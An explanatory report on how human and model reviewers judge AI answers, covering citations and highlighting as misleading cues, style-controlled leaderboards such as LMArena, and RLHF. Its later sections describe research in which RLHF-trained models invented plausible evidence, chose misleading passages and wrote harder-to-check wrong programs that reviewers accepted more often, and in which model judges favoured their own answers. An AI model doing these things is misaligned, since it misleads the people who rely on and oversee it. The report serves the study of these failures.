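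Unopened sources can still make an answer more persuasive. Sources raised participants' confidence even when the model's answer was wrong. For wrong answers without an explanation, confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

The number of references can become a new surface cue. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators tended to judge an answer's credibility by how many references it had, even when the references were irrelevant. In one case, Gemini described the outcomes of a summit in Brussels that never took place and cited credible documents on related subjects. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) found that inaccurate citations were common in three AI search tools of the time, so a working link is not enough to show that a source supports the claim.

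Showing the relevant passage beside each claim, instead of a row of links, removes the number of links as a cue and saves reviewers a click. The team can test whether reviewers read the passages by pairing some claims with genuine passages that don't support them. A reviewer who accepts those claims is treating the presence of a source as proof.

### Highlighting

Highlighting can direct reviewers to the parts of an answer that matter. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts from the question that it uses in its answer. People checked a highlighted answer in 47 seconds on average, nearly 25% less time than without highlights. They accepted 84.5% of the right answers, but also about 45% of the wrong ones.

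Highlighting the model's uncertainty carries a different risk. *SpanUQ* warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the text without highlights, when the system has only failed to detect uncertainty there. The lack of a highlight would then become a surface cue for truth. This is not an experimental result, but a team can test it by seeding false claims in both highlighted and plain text. If reviewers catch fewer of the false claims in plain text than they did before highlighting, the highlighting is causing misplaced trust.

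### Critiques written by a model

A model can also argue that an answer is wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, a model argued against each claim, but people always saw this critique beside an argument in favour. Compared with ChatGPT's usual explanation, the pair of arguments made people's verdicts more accurate where that explanation was wrong and less accurate where it was right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, the pair would have produced fewer correct verdicts overall than the explanation alone.

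Of the reasons people gave for choosing between the arguments, 41.8% were about how convincing the arguments seemed. One participant thought the supporting argument was "trying too hard". A critique can therefore bring back the problem it was meant to solve, because reviewers judge the critique's rhetoric instead of the claim.

A mistaken critique can also turn people against a true statement, as Danry and colleagues found when their AI gave reasons for calling true headlines false. Reviewers should therefore check the claims in a critique too. A critique is most useful when it identifies the faulty claim and cites a passage that contradicts it. The team should attach mistaken critiques to some true answers and count how many of those answers reviewers reject.

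### Advice from an AI lie detector

People resist an AI's advice when it rates someone's account as deceptive. In a December 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues, a simulated AI rated people's written accounts from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful) before participants rated them on the same scale. Participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's when the AI had rated an account as deceptive, but only 5 points closer to "deceptive" when it had rated one as truthful.

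Participants departed furthest from confident accusations, partly because of how departure is measured. Someone who always answers zero is further from a rating of −45 than from −5. But the same would apply to confident verdicts of "truthful", and departures from those did not grow with confidence. The extra resistance therefore seems specific to accusations.

This resistance made the results worse when the AI was accurate. Given one true and one deceptive account, an AI with 89% accuracy would pick out the deceptive one 90% of the time, based on its ratings. People who had its advice would do so 76% of the time, based on theirs. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 for the AI alone and 1.0 for people with its advice. People wrote all the accounts, so reviewers might be more willing to accept an AI's accusation against another AI.

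Bad AI advice can make people's judgements less accurate. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Participants made a guess, saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. When the AI was right only 20% of the time and participants weren't told this, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so recording an independent verdict before seeing the AI's advice did not protect them.

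The drop did not occur when participants were told how accurate the AI was. A team that uses an AI adviser should therefore measure its accuracy on the seeded messages and tell reviewers the result. That may not be enough to make them use good advice, since participants in the study by Loconte and colleagues knew how accurate their AI was and still overruled the more accurate one too often.

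## Correcting ratings for style, and what training on them does to models

Seeded messages are useful because the team knows which ones are true. AI developers don't have this information for much of the feedback they collect. A reviewer sees two answers to the same request, usually without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the one they think is better. These choices are quick to make and suit requests that have no single right answer, but they reflect everything reviewers like about an answer, including its style, and not only whether it is true. Analysts can try to subtract the effect of style afterwards. The problem is more serious when developers train a model on the choices, because training pushes the model towards whatever reviewers prefer.

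### From choices to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices between pairs into a ranking. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of A's answer beating B's depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), converts the gap into the probability that A wins, so a gap of 0 gives 50%. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Ordinary logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most likely. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same models. The choices determine only the gaps between strengths, so a leaderboard has to fix one model's score. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), for example, sets Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 1,000.

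To correct for style, analysts add the difference in style between the two answers as a further term:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·Δstyle)

Here Δstyle might be the difference in length, measured in standard deviations, and γ is how strongly reviewers' choices follow it. In an invented example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, which is a log-odds of 0.405. A's answers are one standard deviation longer, and γ is 0.3. Length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.405, leaving 0.105, so A would win only 52.6% of comparisons between answers of equal length. On the chess rating scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 18.

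A thousand comparisons are too few to establish a lead that small. With that many, the log-odds has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the adjusted lead of 0.105 could be due to chance even if the team knew γ exactly.

The regression can estimate γ only because a model's answers vary in length from one request to the next. If each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, no amount of data could separate a preference for long answers from a preference for the models that write them.

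### Style control on LMArena

LMArena is the best-known leaderboard of this kind. It began as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and is now called Arena. Visitors enter any request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for four features: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02).

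Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual in such analyses, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included part of the effect of length. In the same way, any style coefficient can include the effect of something the analysts did not measure.

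The correction changed the overall ranking considerably:

| Model (August 2024) | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

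The two "mini" models, which are smaller and cheaper, had ranked alongside much larger ones but fell below most of them. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

In April 2025, Arena tested two more features, emoji count and tone. A language model sorted each answer's tone into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. When the regression included these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

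Scale AI found similar preferences on its own leaderboard, where nearly nine in ten users had a college degree. The left-hand answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with more careful work. Correcting for length, formatting and loading time together moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

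As of April 2026, Arena published its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the search ranking default to no style control again in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. This exception implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. The changelog does not list which style features the current default corrects for, so these may or may not include emojis and tone.

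In May 2026, Arena began correcting for two further biases in votes from a new source, comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena-Rank, the open-source package that LMArena released in December 2025, can fit terms for these biases, so a review team can run the same analysis on its own comparisons.

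### What the correction removes

The main objection to style control is that style and quality are correlated. An answer may be long because it works through a problem step by step, which can also make it more likely to be right. LMSYS itself gives this example and warns that its analysis is only observational. When quality improves with length, the regression attributes the improvement to length, so a model that writes long answers for good reasons loses points for them.

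Scale AI's correction for loading time probably removed some of the credit that Claude Opus 4.1 had earned for better answers. That correction alone moved the model, when using extended thinking, from second place to seventh. Extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem before answering, takes time, but Scale AI also found that Claude models did better with it on difficult requests.

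Tone can also be part of what a user asked for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on LMArena, and Arena suspects that this reflects requests such as "roast me". A correction for tone would penalize models for following such requests.

Votes alone can't show how much of γ is merit. To measure this, a team could take answers whose claims it has verified and write a longer version of each that makes exactly the same claims. Any preference for the longer version would then be an effect of style. In the invented example, suppose reviewers chose the longer version 52.5% of the time when it was one standard deviation longer. That is a log-odds of 0.10, so only a third of the original 0.30 correction would be justified. Subtracting 0.10 leaves A with a gap of 0.305 and an adjusted win rate of 57.6%. If reviewers chose the longer version 57.4% of the time, the full correction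 would be right.

Style control can also remove too little of style's effect on ratings. None of the features in LMArena's published analyses measures how confident an answer sounds, even though crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. Even a perfect correction would only show which answer reviewers prefer when style is equal, and they may still prefer the false one.

### When ratings become a training target

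RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually starts from the same kind of choices. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers reviewers will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. A mild preference for long answers moves a model only a few places on a leaderboard, but in training the model gets a higher score each time its answers get longer, whether or not the extra length is useful.

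In April 2025, Meta entered the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version was among the models that fell when LMArena corrected for emojis and tone, so part of its appeal to voters seems to have come from style.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS set of programming problems, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem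 (34 on average).

The researchers trained the question-answering model, based on Llama 2 7B, in two ways: with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this task, and with one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had no large set of human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded the programming model, based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one reviewer and another.

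Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
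|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reviewers accepted more outputs after RLHF, but the models were rarely more correct. The third row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase in acceptance doesn't come from a different mix of questions.

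If the share of correct outputs stayed constant, the first two rows also show which outputs gained approval. As a share of all outputs, wrong outputs that reviewers accepted rose by about 11, 8 and 14 points in the three columns, while correct outputs that they accepted changed by about −5, +1 and 0 points. Nearly all the extra approval therefore went to wrong outputs, so reviewers' sensitivity must have fallen. Most changes of tone, by contrast, mainly shift the criterion.

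Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the column, made more errors judging the model's output after RLHF. This drop in accuracy did not come from lack of effort. Reviewers judging answers used their full three minutes before and after RLHF. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the trained models misled reviewers

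The trained question-answering model misled people mostly through content. Both it and the earlier version invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained version gave plausible statistics. The trained version also picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The earlier version sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which reviewers noticed. The trained version's arguments were more consistent, and its reasoning mistakes were subtler. Telling reviewers to ignore tone and look for consistency and detail would not have protected them, because the training had improved those cues too.

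After RLHF, incorrect programs were less polished. They were more complex and had fewer helper functions, the short named blocks that make code easy to follow. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, a wrong program passed all the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's clearer program passed 58.3% of it.

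When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The harm therefore comes from rewarding outputs that reviewers or their stand-ins approve for bad reasons, not from RLHF itself.

The experiment has several limitations. The models were small and are now old, and only ten people judged the programs. The programming reward was built to mimic people's shortcuts rather than trained on their ratings, so that part shows what happens when training rewards a superficial check. Reviewers would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute, far faster than normal, to finish a whole passage in three minutes. With time to check every quotation, they might have caught many more errors.

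A detector that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

### Approval and accuracy in newer models

Newer evidence suggests that approval and accuracy can still improve separately. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Its system extracts claims from a sample of answers, keeps those that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. By default, these comparisons make up 25% of the combined ranking and votes make up 75%.

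Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way. Models that voters preferred tended to be only slightly more factual, and most of the models with the top voter ratings scored lower as factuality counted for more of the score. Preference scores had risen over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's main models had also become steadily more factual.

This shows that a leaderboard of preferences is a poor substitute for a measure of truth, even for recent models. It is weaker evidence about training than the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because developers change many things between models and Arena did not compare versions that differed only in RLHF. A weak relationship across models also doesn't show that voters ignore errors when they compare two particular answers.

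Here too, averages hide the number of errors. Answers in the search ranking contained more false claims than those in ordinary chat (about 1.1 per answer against 0.65) because they made about twice as many claims, although a slightly larger share of their claims was true (89% against 87%).

Factuality would have its own weakness as a training target. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true on average and beats one whose claims are false on average, so a model could score well by making few checkable claims. Arena relies on the votes to prevent this, since people dislike uninformative answers.

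### Whether model judges avoid the problem

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. Model judges are cheap and can work without breaks, but they can favour the same surface cues that people do. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) collect earlier findings that model judges favour long answers, fluent text, complex sentences and a confident tone. They cite Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, in which crowdworkers, experts and language models compared answers with deliberate flaws, as evidence that model judges favour fluent text regardless of its quality. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) also cites research in which model judges often put a pleasing style above factual substance.

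A judge trained on people's choices is especially prone to repeating their biases because it is trained to predict their votes. If longer answers win more votes, it can use length to predict them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one of the reward models was in effect such a judge, trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Optimising for its scores produced wrong answers that people also accepted more often. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 the company has supplemented its ordinary rankings with ones produced by reward models based on millions of users' preferences. Unless Arena corrects for style, these rankings should reflect much of the voters' stylistic preferences.

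But model judges' ratings can differ recognisably from people's. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a person or a model had produced a group of four judgements. When each judgement scored an answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness, a classifier given only the scores was right 99.6% of the time. With a single score or preference per judgement, accuracy fell to between 57% and 65%. Replacing people with a model can therefore change the pattern of ratings even if the two agree on which answers are better, so a cut-off that suits human scores may not suit a model's.

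Models also favour their own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, that model as a judge would choose them in 68%. Human votes are an imperfect standard, because people respond to style too. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, raise the objection that strong models may favour their own answers because those answers are better. To test this, a team can use questions with known answers and compare how often a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers to the same questions. The comparison is needed because a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

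Style has less influence on a judge whose task is narrower. The search agents in Arena's fact-checking system judge separate claims, so the length, headings and emojis of the full answer should influence them little. The agents can still be wrong, and Arena adjusts their probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels. A review team can test any model judge with the same seeded messages that the team uses to test people. If the judge's criterion shifts with the wording, replacing people with a model has not removed the effect of style.
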